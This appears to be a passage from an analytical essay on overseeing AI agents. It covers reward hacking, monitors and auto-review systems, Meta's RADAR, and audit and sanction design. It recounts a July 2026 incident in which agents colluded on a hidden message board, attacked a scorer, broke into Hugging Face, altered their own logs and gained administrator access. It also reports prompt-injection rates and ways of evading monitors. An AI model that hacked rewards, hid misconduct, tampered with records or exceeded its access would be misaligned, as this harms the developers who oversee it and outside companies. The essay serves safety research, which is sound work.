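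Keeping a reviewer out of training may preserve only a little of its independence, since the judges that Wong and colleagues kept out lost almost as much accuracy as the judge they trained with.

False alarms cause problems in training too. In Wong and colleagues' task, the incentive to work honestly grew with the monitor's recall minus its false positive rate. If a more sensitive grader raised recall from 80% to 90% but also raised the false positive rate from 5% to 25%, the difference would fall from 75 to 65 percentage points, making hacking more attractive.

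### The Qwen team's case against a single reward

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper by Alibaba's Qwen team, argues that no fixed reward can remain reliable as coding agents improve. A good reward has to be practical to compute at training scale, faithful to what people want, and robust against gaming. Each of the common checks lacks one of these qualities.

| Check | Cheap at scale | Faithful | Robust |
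|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Yes | Only in part | Fairly |
| Language-model judge | Yes | Yes | No |
| Expert human review | No | Yes | Yes |

The Qwen team uses different checks for different work. For web pages, a judge that looked only at the code and screenshots rewarded agents for writing more and more code, while a judge that operated the page in a browser did not. For everyday programming, the team learns from how users respond. After the opening request, 20.0% of users' messages expressed dissatisfaction with the agent's last step and only 3.5% expressed approval, so most of the information comes from complaints.

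In the strongest experiment, agents repaired software and a program graded the repairs with tests. An agent could pass by finding the published repair instead of working one out. Agents retrieved a solution in 4.32% of attempts, and 72.34% of those attempts passed, compared with 59.99% overall. The team added a monitor that read the full record of each attempt and lowered the reward for suspicious behaviour. During training, a reviewing agent examined recent attempts for new shortcuts, and the team added recurring ones to the monitor's list.

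| Average over three benchmarks | No monitor | Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests without a flag | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed the tests but was flagged | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The overall pass rate fell by 7.7 percentage points, so a developer who looked only at the tests would have preferred the agent that cheated more. However, the same monitor set the penalties and classified passes as clean or not. If the agent learned a shortcut that the monitor could not recognise, passes that used it would appear in the table as clean.

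The experiment also compares using a monitor with using none, so it does not show that the monitor needed to be updated. The RLAC experiments support the need for updates more directly, because the agent learned to get past a fixed critic more easily than a trained one.

For large programs, the Qwen team used another agent as the evaluator. Some early versions approved code without running it, repaired the code before grading it, or excused failed tests. After successive revisions to its instructions, the evaluator chose the best program on 67.4% of tasks, up from 57.9%. With a still more detailed version, the figure fell to 59.6%, which the team attributes to too many rules. That explanation is doubtful, because there were only 104 tasks, so chance could explain the drop, and a measure of how well the evaluator ranked all the programs barely changed (0.473 against 0.471).

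### Auto-review

An agent can do damage before anyone reviews its finished code, for example by deleting files or sending private data to a website. Codex therefore normally works in a sandbox, which limits the files it can change and blocks network access. It used to ask the user whenever it needed to exceed these limits, unless the user had given it full access. Many users found the requests so disruptive that they approved them without understanding them or wrote rules that allowed almost anything.

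Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a replacement for these requests:

1. Codex works inside the sandbox without asking.
2. When it needs to cross the boundary, it submits the exact action for approval.
3. A second Codex agent considers the user's instructions, the security policy and the likely consequences, then approves or denies the action.
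4. If the reviewer denies it, Codex receives the reason and must find a safer way to continue or ask the user.

In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions within OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. The old system would have interrupted the user 720 times instead of three, so interruptions fell 240-fold. OpenAI says the typical reduction is roughly 200-fold.

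Each denial also gives Codex information about what the reviewer rejects. According to OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, the program stops Codex after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. If a dangerous request had a 9.7% chance of approval each time, and the attempts were independent, at least one of three attempts would be approved 26% of the time. Without a limit on attempts, one would almost certainly be approved eventually.

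The 9.7% comes from OpenAI's tests on synthetic cases of overeager behaviour, where an agent tries to help but exceeds what the user authorised. The reviewer caught the other 90.3%. If it caught the same share of dangerous requests in real use, the seven denials in the sample would imply that it missed fewer than one, on average. But the real rate could be different, and dangerous requests are too rare in OpenAI's own records to measure it well.

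Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that a similar system missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions from employees' sessions. With so few cases, the difference from OpenAI's 9.7% could be due to chance. The system first runs a quick check, then reasons about any action the check flags. The quick check alone would have stopped 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of overeager ones. Adding the reasoning step reduced the harmless actions stopped to 0.4% but increased the overeager actions missed to 17%.

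The two companies also give their reviewers different information. Anthropic's reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its earlier actions, so the agent has less chance to talk it into a bad decision. In Anthropic's tests, adding that material made the reviewer worse at catching overeager actions. OpenAI's reviewer sees the agent's messages to the user and the results of its actions, but not its private reasoning. This gives it more context but makes it easier to mislead.

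### Comparing the reviewer with a person

OpenAI's reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. This shows that it rarely blocks what users would allow, but not that the users were right to allow it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous request during a coding session. Only 13.6% of them rejected it, while Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same requests. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had less to lose because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that routine human approval provides little protection.

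Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in a web page or file to take control of an agent. The attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with Auto-review, so the sandbox and reviewer cut the success rate by about 69%. OpenAI had reported 99.3% recall on its own synthetic injection tests. Those tests used different attacks and tools, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly after the Trajectory Labs test. Still, the result shows how much measured recall can depend on the choice of attacks.

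Auto-review never examines actions inside the sandbox, which made up 93% of the sample. Codex can therefore hack a test by overwriting a test file it has permission to edit, without submitting anything for approval. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that Auto-review does not protect against scheming, where a model deliberately hides its aims, because such a model could submit requests that look harmless. Security testers have misled Auto-review into approving commands, so OpenAI does not present it as a guarantee.

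### How many actions to review at once

Reviewing several planned actions together would take less computation, because the reviewer would read the instructions and background only once. In *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, Han, Yan and Zhang (2026) tested whether it also makes the reviewer better at recognising mistakes. They took correct plans for an online shop's customer-service agent and changed the last action, for instance by exchanging an item for one the customer had not requested. The reviewer then judged the correct and altered plans separately, reading only the last one, two, three, five or eight actions.

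The table shows the results for Llama-3.3-70B. The last column is recall minus the false positive rate, so a reviewer that rejects everything scores zero.

| Actions reviewed together | Recall | False positive rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.5% | 41.9% | 34.6 points |
| 2 | 79.5% | 19.4% | 60.2 points |
| 3 | 89.5% | 54.8% | 34.7 points |
| 5 | 91.5% | 80.6% | 10.8 points |
| 8 | 97.0% | 93.5% | 3.5 points |

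A developer who measured only recall would choose to review eight actions at once, although the reviewer then rejected 29 of the 31 correct plans. All six models in the study did best when reviewing one or two actions at a time, both in the shop and in a second set of tasks involving several apps. The problem also affected a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, whose difference in the shop fell from 95.3 points with one action to zero with eight.

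Much of the decline came from missing information. A reviewer judging an agent's plan to look up an order and then change it does not know what the lookup will return. Han and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B the results of the earlier steps and had it judge the plans again. For plans with eight actions, the false positive rate fell from 93.5% to 29.0%, and the difference rose from 3.5 to 49.0 points. A real reviewer could not have those results before the agent acted.

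This also explains why OpenAI's code reviewer benefited from reading more while these reviewers did not. A repository contains evidence about whether a change will work, whereas a longer list of planned actions leaves more results unknown. The exact figures are uncertain because the shop had only 31 correct plans. The experiment also did not include agents that deliberately spread harm over several steps, which a reviewer that considers each action alone might miss.

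### RADAR at Meta

Meta uses the risk of a code change to decide whether a person needs to review it. The number of changes per developer rose 51% in a year, mostly because of AI agents, and the share reviewed within 24 hours fell. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that can approve a change and add it to Meta's code without a human reviewer.

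RADAR first excludes some kinds of change, such as those to open-source code or code subject to financial controls. A machine-learning model then estimates the risk that each remaining change will cause a production incident, meaning a failure in a live service. If the risk is within a limit that depends on where the change came from, a language model reads the change. It can approve the change only if every part is a kind of change considered safe, such as removing unused code, and the model's confidence is at least 8 out of 10. The change must also pass automated checks.

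| Source of the change | Usual risk limit | Language-model review |
|---|---|---|
| Program that applies a fixed, approved edit | None | No |
| AI agent following instructions with a strong safety record | Safest 50% | Yes |
| Other AI agents | Safest 20% | Yes |
| Human engineer | Safest 5% | Yes |

RADAR can approve changes made under a set of agent instructions only after those instructions have a 60-day record with no incidents and few reversals. RADAR also caps the number of changes per day and excludes instructions with words such as "test" in their names, so that agents cannot alter the testing system without human oversight. Groups within Meta can set their own limits, and one group effectively skips the risk score for automated changes.

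RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and added 331,720 of them to Meta's code. Engineers later reversed RADAR-reviewed changes at one third the rate of other changes, and the rate of production incidents was one fiftieth as high. But Meta chose changes for RADAR that looked safe instead of assigning them at random, and the comparison group included changes it considered too risky.

An example from Adams and colleagues shows how large this effect could be. In it, a risk score catches 60% of incident-causing changes by flagging the riskiest 10% of all changes. The flagged changes cause incidents at 6 times the average rate and the rest at 0.44 times, a gap of more than 13-fold even if nobody reviews anything. RADAR usually accepts a much narrower group than the safest 90%, and its other rules remove further risky changes, so selection could account for most of the 50-fold difference.

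The rates also include changes that RADAR reviewed but did not approve. Of the changes it reviewed, RADAR added only 62% to Meta's code. If these added changes accounted for all the incidents and reversals, and the comparison group contained only changes that reached Meta's code, RADAR's incident rate per added change would be about 1/31 of the comparison group's rate, and its reversal rate would be just over half of the group's.

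Adams and colleagues offer one piece of evidence that does not depend on the comparison group. Experts examined all the incidents and judged that human reviewers would not have caught any of them. This supports the claim that RADAR did little harm, although the experts made that judgment in hindsight.

Meta also relaxed one risk limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, and reports that safety did not get worse. However, its safety figures for this period are the same totals for all 535,290 changes, so they cannot show whether incidents became more common after the limit was relaxed. RADAR also cannot have cut the median time to finish a change by "over 330%", as claimed, because a time cannot fall by more than 100%. If the claim means that human-reviewed changes took 330% longer, the reduction was about 77%.

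Meta could test RADAR more fairly by sending a random sample of the changes it approves to human reviewers before the changes are merged. The reviewers' objections would show which faults people catch and RADAR misses. Comparing later incidents in the sample with those in the other changes RADAR approved would show whether human review prevents any, but the sample would have to be very large because incidents are so rare among low-risk changes.

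## Auditing samples of agents' records after the July 2026 Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's Auto-review and Meta's RADAR judge individual actions and individual code changes, respectively. When hundreds of agents work together for days, someone may have to reconstruct afterwards what they did from the records they left. Three outside researchers had to do this after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026.

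### The incident

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and submit a hidden string of characters, called a flag, as proof. According to the reconstruction in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Many had impossible tasks, because for an estimated 30–40% of the benchmark's targets, the specified flaw did not provide a way into the software.

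Some agents found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 1,200 of them posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, so they could have passed by submitting it. But the benchmark's published description led them to expect a second check on whether they had used the specified flaw. They spent days trying to defeat that check, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. According to Hochberg, OpenAI recognised the intruders as its own agents only after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

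The second check did not exist, but the agents had a reason to attack because they believed it did. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety*, a 2026 paper that models the incident mathematically, concludes that agents have reason to attack any audit that they believe exists and that they can reach.

### Reading 1,300 transcripts

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and examined about 1,300 transcripts, which record each agent's actions and reasoning. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models and could remove non-public information from their report.

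Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long. If they averaged 3 million tokens, or about 2.25 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 150 hours to read one and almost 100 years of full-time work to read them all. The investigators therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol agents search the records and select passages for them to read. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, note that OpenAI had to raise the investigators' usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. The searches used about $400,000 of computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript.

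To check that the records were reasonably complete, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the records covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

The investigators were less sure about the analysis. The GPT-5.6 Sol agents wrote more than a thousand pages, far too much to verify by hand. One left out a large amount of data from a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described an agent's change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was malicious and deceptive. About 5% of the agents in the incident were also GPT-5.6 Sol, so the model was reviewing some agents that ran on the same model. The investigators did not notice the reviewing agents lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

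Some agents had also altered the record of their own actions, in about 7% of the transcripts. Every case the investigators found was a small, obvious test, but they could not rule out more skilful tampering, which might leave no trace. The estimated share of agents interested in tampering depended on the question given to the model that searched for it. A strict definition gave about 20%, while looser ones had given around 50%.

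A small random sample could have revealed the message board much more cheaply. If OpenAI had launched 30,000 agents, the 1,200 on the board would be 4% of them, and a random sample of 100 transcripts would have a 98% chance of including at least one of theirs. At $300 per transcript, analysing the sample would cost $30,000, compared with $9 million for all 30,000. Sampling is worse at finding rare misconduct. The same sample would have only a 27% chance of including any of the 96 transcripts in which the investigators found altered records.

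### False alarms when hacks are rare

To find rare misconduct, a developer can run a monitor on every transcript and have people read only the ones it flags. METR built MALT, a dataset of 10,919 transcripts from 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks, to measure how well such monitors work. The monitors looked for reward hacking and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). At a 5% false positive rate, the best caught 80% to 90% of the real cases.

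Suppose a developer runs a monitor on 10,000 transcripts, 1% of which contain a hack. The monitor catches 85% of hacks and wrongly flags 5% of transcripts without one. It would catch 85 of the 100 hacks and raise 495 false alarms on the other 9,900 transcripts, so only 15% of its 580 alarms would be correct. If hacks were common, a much larger share of its alarms would be correct.

| Share of transcripts with a hack | Hacks caught | False alarms | Precision |
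|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,250 | 250 | 94% |
| 10% | 850 | 450 | 65% |
| 1% | 85 | 495 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 8 or 9 | 500 | 2% |

The monitor is still useful when only 1% of transcripts contain hacks. A person would have to read 100 randomly chosen transcripts to find one hack, but only about seven flagged ones. At half an hour each, the reading time per hack falls from 50 hours to 3.4. For half of the flagged transcripts to contain hacks, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.9%.

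These figures may overstate how well the monitors perform. METR tested them on 2,690 transcripts that people had reviewed, and 62% of those contained misconduct. Most of the examples came from models that METR had told to misbehave, often in obvious ways, and only 103 showed reward hacking that nobody had asked for. METR also warns that some sandbagging leaves no sign in a transcript.

Another 8,229 transcripts in MALT are only presumed to be harmless. METR expects about 6% of those labels, or almost 500, to be wrong. That error matters little where misconduct is common, but if only 1% of transcripts contained hacks, there would be six times as many wrong labels as hacks. A developer therefore needs very careful labels to measure a monitor's performance on rare hacks.

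### Hacking and honest failure

Many false alarms come from agents that tried honestly and failed. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, tested whether a more capable monitor is better at telling such failures from reward hacking. The agent had to match a list of orders with delivery records, and its score was the share of listed orders it marked complete. It could raise the score by removing unfinished orders from the list or marking them complete without evidence.

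Kezendirane labelled each attempt with a counterfactual comparison, in which a program undid the suspected manipulation in the final record and recalculated the score. Suppose an agent processes three of six orders but marks all six complete. Its score falls from 1.0 to 0.5 once the program removes the unsupported marks, so the manipulation had raised it. An agent that processes all six orders but makes mistakes in three also scores 1.0. This is an honest failure, because the program finds no unsupported marks to remove and the score stays the same.

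A Llama model with 8 billion parameters made 60 attempts, including 14 in which it tried to manipulate the score and 35 honest failures. The monitors then judged the records.

| Monitor | Manipulation attempts caught | Honest failures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, manipulation defined by its effect | 4 of 14 | 0 of 35 |
| Llama 8B, forbidden actions listed | 13 of 14 | 20 of 35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, manipulation defined by its effect | 9 of 14 | 1 of 35 |
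| Two fixed rules | 14 of 14 | 1 of 35 |

Depending on its instructions, the small monitor either missed most manipulation or flagged most honest failures. Gemini, which was much better at the task itself, could tell the two apart, but the sample is too small to predict the number of false alarms in practice. The confidence interval for Gemini's false positive rate runs from 1% to 15%, or from about 100 to 1,500 false alarms in 9,900 honest failures.

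The fixed rules did best because Kezendirane wrote them for these two kinds of manipulation. On a third kind, which neither the rules nor the instructions mentioned, Gemini flagged none of 30 examples. It usually described the agent's actions correctly but classified them as an incomplete task. In the larger of the two tests, the small monitor flagged all 25 examples and none of 25 similar honest attempts, but its explanations described actions that the agent had not taken. When it received extra evidence, it also flagged 15 of the 25 honest attempts. A person checking an alarm therefore has to look at the agent's actions, because a monitor can get the verdict right and the explanation wrong, or the reverse.

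In July the evidence was also spread across many agents. *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, by Stein, Brown and colleagues, studies cases where each transcript looks harmless and the misconduct is visible only across several. Their system, Meerkat, groups similar transcripts, then has an agent search the groups for suspicious combinations. On records from CyBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, it found nearly four times as many instances of reward hacking as earlier audits had.

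Meerkat is less reliable on the hardest cases. In one test, six transcripts out of about 600 together amounted to a cyberattack. Meerkat succeeded in one of ten runs with the least reasoning and in five of ten with 13 times as much. Stein and colleagues counted a run as a success if it ranked the transcripts better than chance, which is a lenient standard.

### Rare audits and heavy sanctions

If auditing everything is too expensive, a developer can try to deter misconduct instead of catching all of it. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that heavy sanctions can replace frequent inspection. A 1% chance of a 100-dollar fine costs an offender as much, on average, as a guaranteed 1-dollar fine. Gans and Holden extend this reasoning to AI agents that can hide what they did.

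Suppose breaking a rule is worth 1 to an agent. If it does so openly, an audit has a 90% chance of detecting it. The agent can also spend 0.2 on concealment, which lowers that chance to 10%. Concealed misconduct then has a net gain of 0.8, and the developer deters it if

share of tasks audited × 0.1 × sanction ≥ 0.8

Dividing the net gain by the chance of detection gives 0.8 / 0.1 = 8, so the developer must audit at least a share 8 / sanction of the tasks. With a sanction of 80, that share is 10%. With a sanction of 1 it would be 800%, so no amount of auditing is enough. For open misconduct, the first ratio is only 1 / 0.9, or about 1.1. The general threshold uses the agent's best option:

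share audited ≥ (largest net gain per unit of detection probability that survives concealment) / sanction

If the agent gains more from misconduct than it loses by erasing all the evidence, the chance of detection is zero and the threshold is infinite, so no sanction works. Gans and Holden therefore set three conditions for rare audits to deter every kind of agent: evidence must survive attempts to conceal it, the agent must be unable to learn in advance whether an audit is coming, and the sanction must be able to far exceed the reward for the task.

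Keeping audits unpredictable matters most when they are rare. Suppose an agent gains 1 unit of reward by misbehaving on an unaudited task, and must give up 0.5 units to find out whether a task will be audited. If it finds out and misbehaves only on unaudited tasks, it has a net gain on average whenever the developer audits fewer than half of the tasks. A larger sanction does not change this, because an agent that knows when audits happen is never sanctioned.

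Heavy sanctions also penalize honest work when audits raise false alarms. If the audit wrongly flags 5% of sound work, as the monitors in MALT did, and 10% of tasks are audited, a sanction of 80 takes an average of 0.4 from each honest task. In the example, this halves the extra penalty for concealed misconduct, so the developer has to audit 20% of tasks instead of 10%. Checking each alarm a second time before imposing any sanction would reduce the problem.

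### Why more auditing can catch less

Stronger auditing deters some agents, but those that continue to misbehave have more reason to hide it. Suppose the sanction in the example is only 1, equal to the task's reward. Open misconduct is then worth 1 − 0.9 × (share audited), and concealed misconduct is worth 0.8 − 0.1 × (share audited). The agent switches to concealment when the developer audits more than 25% of tasks.

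| Share of tasks audited | Open misconduct | Concealed misconduct | Chance of catching the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.82 | 0.78 | 18% |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.77 | 3% |
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.70 | 10% |

Raising the share of records audited from 20% to 30% cuts the catch rate from 18% to 3%, although the agent misbehaves just as often. Auditing every record still catches fewer cases than auditing 20% did. A developer who saw only the number of cases caught would conclude that misconduct had almost stopped.

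Hochberg proposes comparing the monitor used in training with one that has no role in it. Suppose 20% of attempts contain concealed cheating, which the training monitor catches 10% of the time and the independent monitor 60% of the time. With no false positives, the first flags 2% of attempts and the second 12%, and the two would agree if the cheating had stopped. Monitors with false positive rates of 5% and 15% would differ by 10 points even without cheating, so the developer has to measure those rates first. Agreement is weak evidence that the cheating has stopped if both monitors miss the same things, as the judges in Wong and colleagues' experiment tended to.

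### Applying the conditions to July

Gans and Holden conclude that the evidence remained reliable in July. Agents altered parts of their transcripts, but the record of the main misconduct survived. The other two conditions were not met. The agents expected to be disqualified if a check caught them, so they could lose at most the credit for the task. An agent with an impossible task would earn nothing by stopping, so it had nothing to lose by cheating. OpenAI had also fixed the scorer in advance instead of choosing it at random after the agents acted, so the agents could benefit from learning how it worked.

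Many agents had already seen a flag that others had obtained illegitimately and thought that this alone would disqualify them. A capped sanction gives such an agent no reason to avoid further misconduct. Similarly, if a law punishes robbery and murder equally, a robber risks no extra punishment by killing a witness. Gans and Holden propose a separate sanction for continuing, large enough to matter even to an agent that expects to fail. Like the first sanction, it works only if continuing leaves evidence or if hiding that evidence is difficult.

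The developer could also plant decoys, such as false passwords that raise an alarm when an agent uses them. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* discusses a suggestion by Gans that even the possibility of decoys might make agents more cautious. The July agents found real Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and used them, so a false password might have revealed the attack early.

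### Credit for stopping

Another way to deter cheating is to give agents some reward for stopping. According to Hochberg, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most of the agents that cheated had no realistic alternative except to stop.

Suppose the developer in the example gives 0.75 for correctly reporting that a task is impossible. Concealed misconduct is still worth 0.8 before sanctions, but its net gain over stopping falls from 0.8 to 0.05. The threshold falls from 8 divided by the sanction to 0.5 divided by the sanction. A sanction of 1, which was previously too small at any audit rate, is now enough if the developer audits half of the tasks. Credit for stopping also reduces the incentive to conceal, whereas more auditing increases it.

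The developer still has to check some reports for false claims, but Hochberg shows that checking too many can be as harmful as checking too few. If a report earns r, the developer checks a share σ of reports without error, and the agent thinks the task has a chance w of being impossible, then

expected value of a report = r × (1 − σ × (1 − w))

Suppose r is 0.9, concealed cheating is worth 0.7, and honest work on a solvable task is worth 0.8, which is a reward of 1 minus 0.2 for effort. The table shows what a report is worth on a task the agent knows it can solve and on one it thinks has a 50% chance of being impossible.

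| Reports checked | Report on a solvable task | Report on a 50–50 task | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.86 | Reports both as impossible |
| 25% | 0.68 | 0.79 | Solves the first, reports the second |
| 100% | 0 | 0.45 | Solves the first, cheats on the second |

If the developer checks every report, an agent that is unsure about a task risks earning nothing for an honest mistake, so it cheats instead. The right share of reports to check here is about 25%, but the developer can calculate it only by knowing what concealed cheating is worth, which depends on how much of it the monitor misses. Rewarding well-supported reports even when they turn out to be wrong might reduce the problem, but it would also reward persuasive excuses.

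OpenAI has adopted part of this approach. Its expanded graders now reward a model for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

### Whether sanctions deter a trained model

Gans and Holden's agents understand the rules and weigh the expected sanction against the gain, whereas a model in training learns mostly from the rewards it receives. If 10% of violations are audited and an audit has a 10% chance of detecting one, only one violation in 100 on average brings the sanction of 80. The agent has a 61% chance of committing its first 50 violations without a sanction, in which case training will reinforce the behaviour each time.

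A larger sanction may not make up for rare audits, because some common training algorithms rescale scores. They compare a group of answers to the same task and divide each score's distance from the average by the spread of scores in the group. If 15 of 16 answers earn the same score and the developer sanctions the other, the sanctioned answer ends up at −3.87 and the rest at +0.26, whether the sanction is 8 or 80. Gans and Holden themselves caution that a sanction on paper need not change how an agent ranks its actions.

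A capable model can also respond to a sanction that it has only read about. The July agents had never experienced the second check, yet it dominated their plans. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) applies ideas from criminology to reward hacking. In its experiment, the agents that cheated almost always recognised in their reasoning that they were breaking the rules, and a third of them considered whether they would be caught. Models can therefore take detection into account and still cheat.

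*Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) gives a more direct example of failed deterrence. In a simulated society of AI agents, a sanctioned agent typically committed its next crime within one hour of game time. One agent, which had been instructed to create conflict, received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept committing crimes. It treated being reported as more conflict. This is weak evidence about training, because the sanctions did not change the model and nearly all of them fell on one agent. But it shows that deterrence depends on an agent's goals, which a developer may not know.

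Hochberg's earlier reanalysis of coding models suggests the opposite, since cheating became less common as penalties grew. Those penalties came from a probe that ran throughout training, so the result does not establish that rare audits would work. A better test would keep the expected penalty constant, for example by comparing a penalty of 8 on every task with a penalty of 80 on a random tenth of tasks, and measure whether the two groups cheat equally often.

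### Reward hacking as a problem of institutional design

Audits, sanctions and credit for stopping are institutions, and there is a case for designing all of training around institutions. An agent that hacks is doing what its rewards encourage, and developers who fix one hack at a time have to keep up with training methods that get better at finding new ones. On this view, developers should instead build something like a legal system, in which honest behaviour is rewarded and several parties with different information check one another.

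In one such design, an agent can appeal at any point by arguing that its task is impossible or its scorer is wrong. It must attach evidence that is easy to check, such as proof that a necessary file is missing, and state the probability that a judge will uphold the appeal. The penalty is the squared difference between that probability and the result, which is 1 if the judge upholds the appeal and 0 if the judge rejects it. Exaggerating the probability therefore raises the expected penalty. If an appeal has a 30% chance of success, claiming 90% gives an expected penalty of 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.7 × 0.81 = 0.57, while claiming 30% gives 0.21.

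After the task, a verifier looks for hacks using an archive of earlier ones, and the agent separately confesses to any it committed. The confession is rewarded separately, so the agent loses no reward by admitting a hack. A second judge with more time and computing power settles disagreements and passes the hardest cases to people. It also audits a random sample of tasks where neither the verifier nor the agent reported a hack, because both may have missed the same one.

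Several parts of this design have some support. The RLAC experiments showed the benefit of a critic that keeps learning, and OpenAI's new graders offer a limited version of the appeal. *Training agents to self report misbehavior* tested something close to the confession by training agents to flag their own misconduct. This significantly reduced the number of successful attacks that went undetected in 15 environments outside the training set, and it worked better than monitors of similar capability. Self-reports are useful because an agent may know about a hack that no transcript reveals.

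*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) provides some of the missing theory. It studies which rules lead an agent to be honest and obedient when its developers know neither what it wants nor what it can do. Its central assumption is that an agent can hide an ability, for instance by deliberately failing a hard problem it could solve, but cannot fake an ability it lacks. A developer who offers credit for stopping faces the problem of hidden ability, since a capable agent might claim that a solvable task is impossible.

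Bergemann and colleagues also consider scoring agents against their peers and linking their rewards so that they compete. The July incident is a reason for caution about both. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments because the results would help the others. If agents value their peers' success, rewarding them for exposing or outperforming one another may not work.

A more basic weakness of the institutional approach is that each part learns from another part's verdicts. An agent that states a 30% chance of success is predicting the judge's decision, which may be wrong. If the verifier, the confession and the second judge share a blind spot, all three can earn perfect scores while missing the same hack. Random audits help only if the auditor has better information, which at some point requires people to read transcripts.

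In the July incident, the agents discussed their plans openly, and an ordinary language-model judge could have recognised that attacking an outside company was wrong. OpenAI had the information it needed but did not act on it in time. A monitor on the agents' reasoning and a way to report impossible tasks would have been far simpler than a system of courts, and both might have stopped the attack before it reached Hugging Face.

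A fuller system would also need protection from the agents. By the end of the period that Wijk and colleagues studied, agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal systems. An agent with such access to the training system could forge an appeal decision or delete an entry from the archive of hacks. The developer therefore has to keep the institutions and their records on systems that the agents cannot reach.
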